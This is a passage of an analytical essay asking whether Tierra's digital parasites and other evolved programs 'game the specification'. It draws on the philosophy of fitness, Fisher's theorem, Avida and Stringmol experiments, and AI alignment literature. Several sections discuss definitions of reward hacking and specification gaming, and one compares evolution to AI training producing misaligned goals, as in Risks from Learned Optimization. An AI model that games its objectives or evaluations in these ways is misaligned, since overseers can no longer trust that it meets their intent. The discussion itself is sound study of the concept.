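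The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains that Ryle thought category mistakes were meaningless, and that philosophers could dissolve some puzzles by showing that they rest on such mistakes. If "Tierra's parasites game the specification" were a category mistake, nothing that happened in a run could count for or against it, and the dispute would disappear with neither side proved right.

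The view that category mistakes are meaningless remains popular, but it has trouble with some ordinary sentences. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense, which is hard to explain if "her toothbrush is pregnant" means nothing. "That is green" is fine when somebody points to a pen and very odd when "that" refers to the number two, although the sentence has the same meaning both times. The philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed the view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

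Unlike "Saturday is in bed", the sentence about parasites could have been true. Ray could have given extra processor time to programs that solved a problem, and a parasite could have collected it by copying a neighbour's answer.

Presupposition is a closer comparison, and some philosophers use it to explain category mistakes in general. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke. So does "George hasn't stopped smoking", and both are out of place if he never did. But "If George used to smoke, he has stopped" doesn't presuppose that he did. Similarly, the sentence about parasites presupposes that the organisms had an objective, and its denial can wrongly suggest that the parasite met that objective as intended. "If organisms were supposed to copy themselves unaided, the parasite gamed the specification" avoids this problem. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence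 with a false presupposition is false or neither true nor false, but both views allow that it can be meaningful without being true.

"Meaningless" is therefore the hardest verdict on the claim to defend. In the narrow sense of "specification", the claim is meaningful but false, or at least not true, because Tierra specifies no objective. In the broad sense, the claim might be true, but anyone making it has to name a purpose that the exploit defeated and examine each case separately.

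### Applying the tests to Tierra's organisms

The 45-instruction parasite relies on Tierra's pattern search and on memory protection that blocks only writing. It doesn't defeat the purpose of either, because it runs its host's copying code without changing it. The parasite also served Ray's larger aim, since he expected diversity to grow mainly through organisms adapting to one another and found it "encouraging" that this had already begun in Tierra.

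The parasite did not game the specification in the broad sense either. It resembles a student who copies homework, because it gets its result from somebody else's work. But copying defeats the purpose of homework, which is for the student to learn, and nothing in Ray's account suggests that he had a further purpose that required each organism to carry its own copy routine. He did want organisms to become more complex, and the parasite is simpler than its host. But he hoped for this from a whole community over a long period, and the community that contained parasites went on to evolve immunity and hyper-parasites.

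With the 22-instruction replicator, the rule and its purpose hardly differ. Equal slices of processor time pushed evolution towards the efficiency that Ray was measuring, partly to learn whether evolution could improve ordinary machine code. The replicator did extremely well by that measure. If it belongs anywhere on Krakovna and colleagues' spectrum, it is near Move 37. It is a failure only if an optimisation experiment is judged by the hope that complexity would grow.

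72etq is the hardest case because the rule it exploited had a stated purpose. Ray meant the size-neutral setting to give every instruction the same chance of being executed, regardless of the organism's size. 72etq defeated that purpose without breaking the rule by requesting a block twice as long as its program.

This case has a written rule, a stated purpose and behaviour that satisfies the rule without serving the purpose, but it lacks an objective. The slicer's setting was a condition under which organisms competed, and no organism had the task of keeping the competition fair.

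Ray's report of the result comes closer to supplying an objective. He presented 72etq as a greater optimisation than the 22-instruction replicator, although both execute six instructions for each one they copy, because he counted 72etq's doubled time slice as halving that number. The halved figure is a fair guide to how fast 72etq could reproduce in competition, but it overstates how efficient the code is, because the extra time did not reduce the number of steps 72etq needed. If Ray had bred programs by that figure to get faster software, 72etq would have been a clear case of specification gaming. But he calculated it afterwards, and it had no effect on which organisms reproduced.

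So 72etq did not game a specification in the narrow sense, but it did in the broad sense, if the specification is only the slicer's size-neutral setting. Some readers will reject even this because a rule for sharing processor time doesn't require anything of the organisms. The objection has some force, but the broad sense is meant to cover cases where something exploits a difference between how its world works and how the designer assumed it worked, as both 72etq and the sliding robot did. This conclusion doesn't apply to Ray's larger aim, since he regarded 72etq as a success.

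### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions are at least as narrow. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes specification gaming as exploiting "a literal reward specification" in a way that diverges from the designer's intent, which excludes all three organisms. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploits that arise during training, while others include any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training. Tierra has no evaluation function, so neither usage covers it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires an optimisation process that favours outputs with a high proxy reward while making the true result worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition by Laidlaw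 and colleagues, which requires a correlated proxy.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as occurring when the proxy reward for some action in some state is far higher than the true reward. This definition gives unstable answers for worlds without a score, such as Tierra. If every organism in Tierra received a constant score of 1,000 whatever it did, that could count as hacking, whereas a constant score of zero might not. Evolution would proceed identically in both cases because the score would affect nothing. This is a reason to avoid the definition here, but not to change a verdict.

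*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising machine learning results that Krakovna co-authored, also bears on the broad sense. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment. The second description suits 72etq quite well, since size neutrality was an intended constraint. But the paper presents both as effects of optimising an objective and describes the categories as somewhat overlapping, so the second label fits 72etq better but doesn't settle whether it had anything to game.

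*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes a fault in the environment's rules. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two sets of rules for how the environment changes. The two sets are exploitable if one policy does better than another under one set and worse under the other. With a constant reward, all policies score the same under any rules, so there is nothing to exploit. Specification gaming therefore still requires an objective, even when the environment counts as part of the specification.

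If copying is the reward, however, 72etq fits the definition closely. Suppose an organism with an unrolled loop can double its request for memory, and slices follow a program's true length, as the purpose of the size-neutral setting implies. Doubling would then make copying slightly less efficient and bring no benefit. In Tierra as Ray built it, the extra processor time more than makes up for the lost efficiency, so doubling becomes the better choice. The paper is about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, whereas the inaccurate model here would be the designer's. The comparison also treats leaving copies as an objective, though Tierra's code never defines it as one.

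## Whether natural selection for replication is an objective

Natural selection in Tierra might have an objective even though nobody wrote down that its organisms should leave copies. If selection always increased some quantity, it would be reasonable to call that quantity its objective and to ask whether parasites achieve it by improper means. Biologists disagree about whether such a quantity exists. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch reports that ecologists who study behaviour routinely assume that selection maximises fitness and teach this in their textbooks, while most population geneticists, who work out mathematically how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

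### When average fitness has to rise

Suppose that each type of organism, i, copies itself at a constant rate fᵢ and makes up a share xᵢ of the population. The average rate is f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives the speed at which each share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Types that copy themselves faster than average become more common, and slower types become rarer. To see what happens to the average, multiply each type's change by its rate and add the results. Because the deviations from the average cancel out, the sum simplifies to

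df̄/dt = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the copying rates. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types copy themselves equally fast. If half of a population has a rate of 1 and half has a rate of 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average initially rises at 0.25 per unit of time. It approaches 2 as the slower type disappears.

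A Tierra run without parasites behaves roughly like this when the slicer gives every organism the same share of processor time. Programs that copy themselves in fewer steps replace those that need more, and an observer could predict much of the run by assuming the system was searching for the fastest copier. But the equation leaves out mutation, and in some experiments slower replicators win because they tolerate mutation better.

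Even where the equation holds exactly, it contains no target. It applies equally well to savings accounts that pay different interest rates. If nobody deposits or withdraws anything, the accounts with the best rates hold a growing share of the money, so the average rate earned on all of it rises at a speed equal to the variance in the rates. This happens whether or not any depositor wants it or knows about it.

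The geneticist R. A. Fisher published a more general result in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Birch explains it with a version for separate generations:

Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄.

Here W̄ is the average fitness of the first generation, and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the effects of single genes. Average fitness falls in some models, including one that Fisher constructed, although many readers took the theorem to mean that natural selection always raises it.

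In 1972 George Price proposed a reading that makes the theorem exactly true. On this reading, the left-hand side is only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if every variant of a gene kept its initial average effect on fitness. But these effects often change, because a variant's effect can depend on which other genes accompany it or on how common it is.

Birch doubts that the part Fisher isolated is the part selection causes. Selection changes how common genes are, and this changes their average effects, so selection also causes some of what the theorem leaves out. One proposed defense is that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes all the other genes. Birch replies that in the difficult cases selection can't act without changing that environment, so the defense only restates the condition under which average fitness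 was already known to rise.

Some of the difficulties in biology come from sexual reproduction. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, but they can't reliably pass on the protective combination, because a child receives only one gene of the pair from each parent. Selection therefore can't give everyone the best combination. Digital organisms usually copy their whole program, so they avoid this problem. But their success can still depend on which other organisms are present, as it often does in Tierra.

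### Organisms that act as if they had a goal

Another way to defend the idea of an objective is to look at individual organisms instead of the population's average. The biologist Alan Grafen has spent many years trying to justify treating an organism as if it were an agent maximising its fitness. As Birch describes the project, Grafen combines an equation for changes in gene frequency with an optimisation problem of the kind economists use, with a set of options and a quantity to maximise. He then proves links between the two. If every organism already has the best available option, for instance, no available alternative would gain from selection. If organisms differ in how well they do, each gene's frequency changes by an amount equal to its covariance with their success.

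*The purpose of adaptation* also defends this approach, starting from Fisher's theorem. It argues that organisms should look as if maximising fitness were their purpose, though they need not achieve it perfectly. This "as if" reasoning works well for Tierra. Supposing that a parasite is trying to leave copies explains why it calls a label that it doesn't contain. But on that supposition the parasite is pursuing its goal in the ordinary way, so it would be odd to accuse it of gaming that goal.

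Grafen's side also has to choose the quantity that organisms seem to maximise. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) defends inclusive fitness, a measure that W. D. Hamilton introduced in the 1960s, rather than the number of offspring. Inclusive fitness starts with the offspring an organism would have without help or harm from others, then adds the effects of its behaviour on its own and others' offspring, each weighted by relatedness. In the simplest case, selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b the number the recipient gains and r their relatedness.

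Levin and Grafen accept that counting offspring correctly predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But they argue that offspring number "is not a design principle", because it depends partly on what an organism's neighbours do, which the organism can't control. They also accept that inclusive fitness is hard to define when the effects of several organisms' actions don't simply add up. They defend it as an approximation that has helped biologists predict behaviour, and don't claim a theorem that covers every case.

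Biologists were still arguing about the right quantity in November 2026. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply to Fromhage and colleagues, who want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that also counts the help and harm an organism receives. In one disputed example, a species breeds in pairs, and one member of each pair has two offspring, but only if the other helps. If inclusive fitness excludes everything that depends on a partner, the breeder gets no credit for its own offspring, and helping always looks better than breeding. Fromhage and colleagues consider this a fault in inclusive fitness. Wild and West agree that the conclusion is absurd but think it rests on a misreading. In their view, the calculation should exclude only how an organism's partners differ from the population average.

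The same dispute would affect the score of Tierra's 45-instruction parasite. All its offspring depend on a host's copying code, so a measure that excluded every effect of other organisms would score it at zero, even while it was spreading. On Wild and West's reading, the general supply of hosts is part of the background that every organism faces, so the parasite's offspring still count toward its score. Selection in Tierra would proceed the same way under either calculation, whereas in specification gaming the score is part of the system, and changing it changes which behaviour succeeds.

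Grafen's links connect selection with optimal behaviour, but they don't imply that selection will produce it. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that the links would hold even if genetic constraints kept most organisms from becoming well adapted. Birch adds that they are compatible with evolution that goes round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each type displaces the one before and no type is best overall. Grafen's original proof also assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on other organisms, which rules out parasites. He later extended it to social behaviour, but Birch describes the case in which fitness depends on how common a type is as "largely unfinished business".

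*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on natural purpose, distinguishes two easily confused uses of "fitness". Biologists use the word to describe how traits spread when they help their bearers reproduce, and also to name a goal that explains why an organism's parts work together. The replicator equation uses fitness only in the descriptive sense, but a parasite can game fitness only if fitness is a goal.

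### A calculation with hosts and parasites

A small model shows how average fitness can fall when one type depends on another. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let h be the share of hosts in the population, and let every other organism be a parasite. Hosts copy themselves at rate 1. A parasite copies itself faster than a host when hosts are easy to find and can't copy itself at all without them, so let its rate be 2h. The average rate is then

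h·1 + (1 − h)·2h = 3h − 2h².

With hosts alone, h and the average rate are both 1. A rare parasite that enters this population has a rate of almost 2, so it spreads. This raises the average at first, to a maximum of 1.125 when three quarters of the organisms are hosts. Parasites still copy themselves faster than hosts at that point, at a rate of 1.5, so they continue to spread and the average falls. The shares stop changing at h = 0.5, where hosts and parasites both have a rate of 1 and the average is therefore 1 again.

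The model so far assumes that parasites harm hosts only by competing with them. Suppose parasites also slow hosts down, so that the host rate is 0.5 + 0.5h. Hosts alone still have a rate of 1, but the two types now have equal rates only when h is 1/3, where the average rate is 2/3. Selection has reduced the average copying rate by a third.

| Share of hosts | Parasite rate | Host rate, no direct harm | Average, no direct harm | Host rate, with harm | Average, with harm |
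|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (if rare) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.875 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | – | – | 0.67 | 0.67 (equilibrium) |

Tierra's first parasites resemble the version without direct harm, since a host kept its code and processor time. Hyper-parasites are closer to the version with harm, because they took over the processors of the organisms they exploited. Both versions are simpler than Tierra, where the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles instead of stabilizing.

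The averages fall because the copying rates are no longer constant. The average now changes for two reasons, since faster types become more common and the rates themselves also shift:

df̄/dt = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² + Σ xᵢ(dfᵢ/dt).

In the version without direct harm, the variance at h = 0.6 is 0.0096, so the spread of the faster type alone would raise the average by 0.0096 per unit of time. But hosts are becoming scarcer, which reduces the parasites' rate and lowers the average by 0.0384, so the average falls by 0.0288 overall. On Price's reading, Fisher's theorem concerns only the rise of 0.0096. The example also supports Birch's objection, because hosts become scarcer only as a result of selection for parasites.

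The parasites in this model would look a lot like specification gamers if the objective were a high average copying rate, because each does well on its own count of copies but together they lower the average. They would be meeting the objective if it were for each organism to leave as many copies as it could. Nothing in the model is a reason to prefer either description. Ray gave no reason either, since he wanted diversity and complexity from Tierra, not a high average copying rate.

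### What remains when the average falls

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, thinks that a weaker form of maximisation can survive in such cases. Under frequency-dependent selection, a trait has no fixed fitness, because its fitness changes with the population. But an organism can still have the trait that does best given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a best response. When half the organisms in the model without direct harm are hosts, both types are best responses, because no organism would copy itself faster as the other type.

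Okasha's main example is the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight over it, in which case the loser's payoff is −C. If C is greater than V, the population settles when the share of hawks is V/C. With V = 2 and C = 4, a population of doves has an average payoff of 1, but hawks invade until they make up half the population. The average payoff is then 0.5, although no animal could do better by switching strategy while the others keep theirs.

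Okasha and Paternotte conclude that maximisation by individuals and maximisation of the average are distinct, and that either can occur without the other. They add that the replicator equation doesn't always lead a population to a state that resists invasion by new types, and Okasha notes that in some models no such state exists. Best response therefore can't serve as a general objective of natural selection, although it describes many of the equilibria that selection reaches. The chapter *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem* similarly concludes that populations climb towards a fitness peak, as in the old picture of evolution, only under particular conditions and usually not by the steepest route, so comparing natural selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

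Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out exactly when selection can be said to optimise anything at all. They write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E, where the environment includes all the other organisms. An optimisation principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

sign[ρ(X, E)] = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

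In words, it must be possible to give each type a single score, ψ, that doesn't depend on the environment. The environment may make life harder or easier for every type, but it can't change how the types rank.

Self-sufficient organisms in Tierra come close to meeting this condition. With the slicer's settings fixed, each needs a certain number of turns to copy itself. That number could serve as the score, since a program that needs fewer turns has an advantage whether or not memory is crowded. The host and parasite model fails the condition. The parasites' share grows when nearly all organisms are hosts and shrinks when nearly all are parasites. The parasite would therefore need the higher score in the first case and the host in the second, which no fixed pair of scores allows.

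So selection in Tierra may have something to optimise early in a run, but not after the first parasite appears. Ecologists consider it usual for selection to have nothing to optimise. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) cite several studies to support the view that evolution rarely optimises, and note that frequency dependence arises naturally when organisms share an ecosystem.

Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) argue in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that organisms nearly always alter the conditions for one another, because otherwise a population with a positive growth rate would grow without limit and one with a negative growth rate would die out. In a lasting population, crowding and competition bring the long-run growth rate of every resident type to exactly zero, however well it replicates. For example, when memory in Tierra is full, births and removals balance whether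 the organisms have 80 instructions or 22. To predict what happens next, biologists therefore ask whether a rare mutant could grow in the environment that the residents have created.

None of this quite proves that natural selection has no objective, because a designer can set an objective that depends on other competitors. Taylor describes an experiment in which Danny Hillis evolved both programs for sorting lists of numbers and the lists used to test them. Hillis rewarded the programs for sorting correctly and the lists for making the programs fail, so each population's success depended on the other. Taylor points out that both were still competing in a game that Hillis had specified. Similarly, each player in a chess tournament has a clear objective, even though the average score per game is always half a point, however much the players improve.

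Maximisation is therefore a poor test of whether something is an objective. The average interest rate on a set of savings accounts rises without anyone aiming for it, and players in a tournament have a goal even though their average result never rises. Hillis's experiment differs from Tierra because he chose what counted as success and wrote it into the software.

### If the objective is leaving copies

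Saying that the objective is simply to leave copies raises an old problem in the philosophy of biology. Critics of Darwin have long complained that "survival of the fittest" is empty if the fittest are by definition those that leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists have often encouraged this complaint by defining fitness that way. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

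The same circularity is a problem for the claim that parasites game replication. Specification gaming means satisfying a specification without achieving the intended outcome. If the specification and the intended outcome are both to leave copies, a parasite that satisfies the specification has also achieved the outcome, so it has not gamed replication.

Once a researcher chooses a particular way of counting replication, the count can differ from actual replication. Ray had to stop mutants in Tierra from producing large numbers of empty cells. If a researcher had scored organisms by how often they executed the "divide" instruction, these mutants would have scored very well without leaving any working descendants. They would have gamed the researcher's count, though natural selection did not reward them for producing empty cells.

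Philosophers of biology usually answer the charge of circularity by treating fitness as a propensity, a disposition to leave a certain number of offspring. An organism can be fit without ever reproducing, just as glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On an early version of this view, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a probability above one half of leaving more offspring. If two identical organisms in Tierra start copying at the same moment and a random mutation destroys one before it finishes, they leave different numbers of copies even though their propensities were the same. "Fitter organisms leave more copies" is then a claim about what is likely, and a particular run can contradict it.

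This reply keeps the theory of natural selection from being empty, and it also separates how many copies an organism leaves from how many it was disposed to leave. The difference between the two is due to luck, so it does not amount to gaming. An organism that leaves many copies by accident has exploited nothing. The parasite, however, succeeds because of how its code works when hosts are nearby, so in that environment it has a high propensity to leave copies as well as a high count.

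One of the propensity view's own difficulties is a more promising place to look for a gap. An organism with more immediate offspring may have fewer descendants, as when a bird lays too many eggs and all its chicks starve. Variation in the number of offspring matters too. If one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two a year, but over two years the first lineage multiplies by four and the second by three. A good definition therefore has to state how far ahead to look.

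Some definitions of fitness adjust the expected number of offspring for variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that such a formula may never be complete, because organisms respond to one another's ways of reproducing, and each response can change what works. The formula might need a separate term for every strategy and counter-strategy, which nobody could list in advance. Tierra's hosts, parasites and hyper-parasites are a small example, since resistance to parasites gave a host no advantage until parasites existed.

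The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey as more promising. Their measure of fitness avoids an open-ended list of corrections by using the growth rate of an organism's line of descent as the number of generations increases without limit. They calculate this rate by considering every way the line could turn out and weighting each by its probability. An organism whose possible lineages all eventually die out has a fitness of zero, however many offspring it has at first.

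By that standard, some of the programs that dominated Tierra failed, such as the long programs that took over two populations shortly before those populations died out. An organism can evidently copy itself well in the short term while its descendants are heading for extinction. If Ray had wanted lasting lineages and had used early copying to measure them, this would have been a reasonable example of specification gaming. But he assigned neither as a goal, so the case shows a conflict between two measures of fitness.

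The long-run standard also suits Tierra badly. Memory there is limited, so no lineage can have a long-run growth factor above one. Programs that copy themselves at very different speeds could all receive the same value if their lineages persisted, so an objective defined this way would leave out most of what happens in a run.

### A condition to meet or a target to approach

Researchers in artificial life have generally described their worlds as having no target. In 1989, Norman Packard used the phrase "intrinsic adaptation" to mean adaptation that arises from interactions within a system, rather than adaptation towards a fitness function that somebody has specified. *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution* (Bedau and Seymour, 1995) describes a later, similar world. Its agents live on a grid where food reappears at intervals, and their survival and reproduction depend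 implicitly on their metabolism and how well they find food. The designers chose the food and the metabolism, but they didn't score the agents for foraging.

Ray put the point more strongly. He complained that organisms copied by the simulation software "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", and he built Tierra to give them that freedom. Organisms in Tierra don't literally write or choose a function, but they can change what affects another organism's replication. As parasites spread, they gave a host's labels a new effect on how many copies it left, and these parasites had evolved in Tierra rather than being added by the designer.

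Taylor's criticism of Tierra suggests that this freedom is limited. Taylor thinks parasites appeared because particular features of the system and of the ancestor program Ray wrote made them very easy for evolution to find, and that the restricted ways in which organisms can interact allow only a narrow range of innovations. Ray's choices therefore influenced which implicit fitness functions could arise, but they didn't set an objective, because they didn't specify a result for evolution to reach.

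Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who develop search methods without objectives, argue that survival and reproduction are better understood as a condition organisms must meet than as a target evolution approaches. A target is normally something a search has not yet reached, but the first living things could already reproduce, and evolution has since accumulated many different ways of doing so. Lehman and Stanley built a search method on this idea, which requires candidates to pass a minimum test and then favours those that behave in new ways.

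Their argument fits the start of a Tierra run very well. The ancestor could copy itself before evolution began, so if copying were the target, Ray had already reached it by writing the ancestor by hand. The argument fits less well once memory is full, because faster competitors can then drive a slow copier to extinction even though it can still reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley's view can accommodate this if the condition can become stricter as competitors improve. What an organism needs to persist then depends on its rivals, and may be speed at one time and resistance to parasites at another. This describes Tierra better than a fixed target does. It also leaves little room for gaming, because an organism that persists by an unforeseen route has still met the condition. The condition can be gamed if a designer sets it to obtain something else, as an employer's entrance test can be when applicants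 cheat. Ray did want something else from Tierra, but he didn't make self-copying a test for it.

### The comparison with human evolution

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, also disagree about whether evolution "aimed" at genetic fitness when it produced humans. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, compares natural selection to a training process that optimises for reproductive success but produced humans, who have other goals. On this view, people who choose to have few children show that a training process can fail to pass its objective on to the system it trains.

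Kaj Sotala objected in a 2023 essay that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the thing selected. Selection favoured particular traits, such as sexual desire and attachment to children, in the environments where people's ancestors lived. The theory considerably supports this objection, because the traits that raise fitness vary with the environment and with what other organisms do. Grafen's work partly supports the opposing view, because many traits do look as if they were designed to increase inclusive fitness, though a trait can look designed for a purpose without having been given one.

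Contraception, the usual example in this debate, is a poor example of specification gaming. Gaming means doing well on a specification while missing its purpose. People who use contraception generally have fewer children than they otherwise would, so if fitness is the specification, they do badly on it. The example works only if sexual desire is the specification and children are the intended outcome, which requires natural selection to have had intentions. It also depends on a difference between what people want and how many descendants they leave, and no such difference can arise for Tierra's parasite because it has no wants.

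## Experiments on what selection favours when nothing is scored

If replication is the implicit objective of these worlds, selection should increase some measurable quantity, most obviously copying speed. Ray used copying speed to judge how far evolution had gone in Tierra, and it predicts the winner when two self-sufficient programs differ in nothing else. Later experiments covered harder cases, with frequent mutations or parasites. Others started with no program that could copy itself.

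### Slow copiers that displaced fast ones

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001) reports the best-known of these experiments, which used Avida. The researchers started two populations from each of 40 different organisms. The two populations in each pair evolved in the same environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. The researchers then compared the most common program in each population. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers had the two programs from each of these 12 pairs compete directly at a range of mutation rates.

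In all 12 pairs, the faster program won at low mutation rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, add that in two pairs the faster program lost at high rates even though, without mutations, it copied itself more than ten times as fast as its rival.

The test organisms had all evolved in Avida, in an environment that gave programs extra processor time for performing certain logical functions, so this world was not strictly free of scores. A program could replicate quickly because its copying code was efficient or because it had earned more processor time, and replication rate alone does not distinguish the two. The rewards cannot explain why the winner changed, though, because only the mutation rate differed between competitions. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms*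 (1999) describes simple Avida programs that had evolved under selection for rapid replication alone. Repeating the competitions with programs like these would be a cleaner test.

Wilke and Adami explain the result with a thought experiment. Suppose that half of all offspring carry a mutation, and that every mutation is either harmless or lethal. In strain A one mutation in ten is harmless, and in strain B one in five. Then 55 per cent of A's offspring are viable, meaning they can reproduce, compared with 60 per cent of B's. If A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, it leaves 0.825 viable offspring in the time B leaves 0.6, so A outcompetes B. If nearly every offspring carries a mutation, the viable shares fall to about 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. A then leaves 0.15 viable offspring in the time B leaves 0.2, so B outcompetes A despite copying itself more slowly.

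In general, a strain grows at the rate σQ, where σ is its copying speed and Q is the share of its offspring that work. Wilke and Adami assume that Q falls with the mutation rate μ as e^(−αμ), where α is larger for strains that mutations damage more easily. If A is the faster and more fragile strain, it wins as long as

μ < ln(σ_A/σ_B) / (α_A − α_B).

In their example, A copies itself 10 per cent faster than B, and α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. B outcompetes A once the mutation rate exceeds 0.48 per genome. If A were 50 per cent faster, the mutation rate would have to exceed about 2 per genome for B to win.

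The phrase "survival of the flattest" comes from a map on which similar programs lie close together and height stands for replication rate. A fast but fragile program sits on a narrow peak, so most of its mutants land far below it. A robust program sits on a lower, flatter peak, and its mutants replicate nearly as well as it does. The robust programs spread for the usual reason, which is that more of their offspring could reproduce. Caltech's announcement described them as "unselfish" because they support the mutants around them, but these mutants are their own descendants.

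Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs. The original populations had evolved for 1,000 generations at 0.5 or 2 mutations per genome copied, and the slower programs had begun to win at rates between 0.88 and about 3.6. Avida gives each organism an arbitrary starting priority for processor time so that they don't all reproduce at once. The original experiment used one fixed set of priorities for each pair, whereas Comas and colleagues drew a new set for every competition. Slower programs still won at high mutation rates, but the average mutation rate at which they began to win rose from 1.39 to 2.05. In one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair no longer gave a clear pattern. The effect is therefore real, but the mutation rate at which it begins depends partly on chance in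 the starting priorities.

These mutation rates are also much higher than those in Tierra, where an 80-instruction program has fewer than 0.1 copying errors per offspring. Robustness probably mattered little to Tierra's small organisms, for which speed remains a good guide to which will win. At Tierra's rates, a 1,000-instruction program would have between 0.4 and 1 error per offspring, which overlaps with the range in which the slower program began to beat the faster one in some of the Avida pairs.

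Robustness can't simply replace speed as the quantity that selection increases. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports competitions between fragile and robust types in a model of RNA-like molecules. Both types replicated about equally well overall, yet the fragile types won every pairing except one, in which the mutation rate was close to the highest that the fragile type could survive. The robust types also had far more parasites around them.

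Theorists call that limit the error threshold, and beyond it a population loses its genetic information. In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) use a very simple model to show that the threshold lies where the mutants are no longer at a disadvantage to the original type. The loss of the original type then resembles selection for a more robust competitor rather than a failure of selection.

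### Copying more slowly in the presence of parasites

Parasites can also lead selection to favour slow copying at ordinary mutation rates. The clearest evidence comes from Stringmol, a world of short programs, called strings, that copy one another instead of themselves. When two strings meet, they may bind and run as one program, which produces a copy of one of them if it works. As in Tierra, shorter programs are quicker to copy. A parasite is a string that another string copies but that cannot copy the other in return. It needs no copying code, so it can be very short.

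Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, placed 100 hand-written Stringmol replicators on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each string could bind only to its neighbours. Stringmol sets no task, and every string has the same small chance of vanishing at each step, whatever it has done. In that respect it has fewer designed preferences than Tierra, where errors bring an organism closer to removal by the "reaper". The paper cites Tierra as a system with an explicit fitness function that keeps its population going. This may refer to the reaper, although the reaper doesn't calculate a score for reproduction.

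Parasites appeared almost immediately in the Stringmol runs. In an earlier version without a grid, they had quickly driven whole populations to extinction. With the grid, 12 of 20 runs died out and eight lasted the planned two million steps. In those eight, parasites gained on the replicators from behind, but the replicators spread into empty space in waves, which always kept some of them ahead.

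Selection does not seem to have simply increased copying speed, which should have made the surviving replicators shorter and quicker. They became shorter at first in seven of the eight runs, but copying time hardly fell. In the second half of the runs, program length and copying time mostly increased, while the populations generally grew.

The researchers traced the code of one run in detail to find out why. By step 600,000, the most common replicator had acquired what they call a self-scan, in which it overwrote its own code with an identical copy before copying its partner. This produced nothing and took time, so it also delayed the copying of parasites. An equal delay for both reduces the advantage parasites get from being short. The replicator needed 183 steps to copy another of its own kind and 129 to copy a parasite, so parasites were copied 1.42 times as fast. If the self-scan took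 60 of those steps in each case (a figure chosen for illustration), the times without it would be 123 and 69 steps, and parasites would be copied 1.78 times as fast.

The self-scan had a side effect too. Overwriting uses the same error-prone instruction as ordinary copying, so it roughly doubled the mutation rate.

About 80,000 steps later, a longer replicator was spreading. It needed 262 steps to copy its own kind, compared with 230 for the hand-written original. Partway through, its code passed control to the partner string, and copying began only if the partner contained an instruction that passed control back. Strings of the same type contained that instruction and short parasites did not, so the replicators had in effect evolved a test for distinguishing their own kind from parasites. One parasite that had exploited earlier replicators now spent 218 steps bound to the new type without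 being copied, and during that time it couldn't bind to anything else.

New parasites soon passed the test. Most were mutants of the current replicators, so they inherited the right instruction but lost some of the others. The replicators then accumulated further checks, and by step 1,500,000 only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites left, the checks no longer helped much, so replicators lost them and became shorter and simpler again. Parasites then returned.

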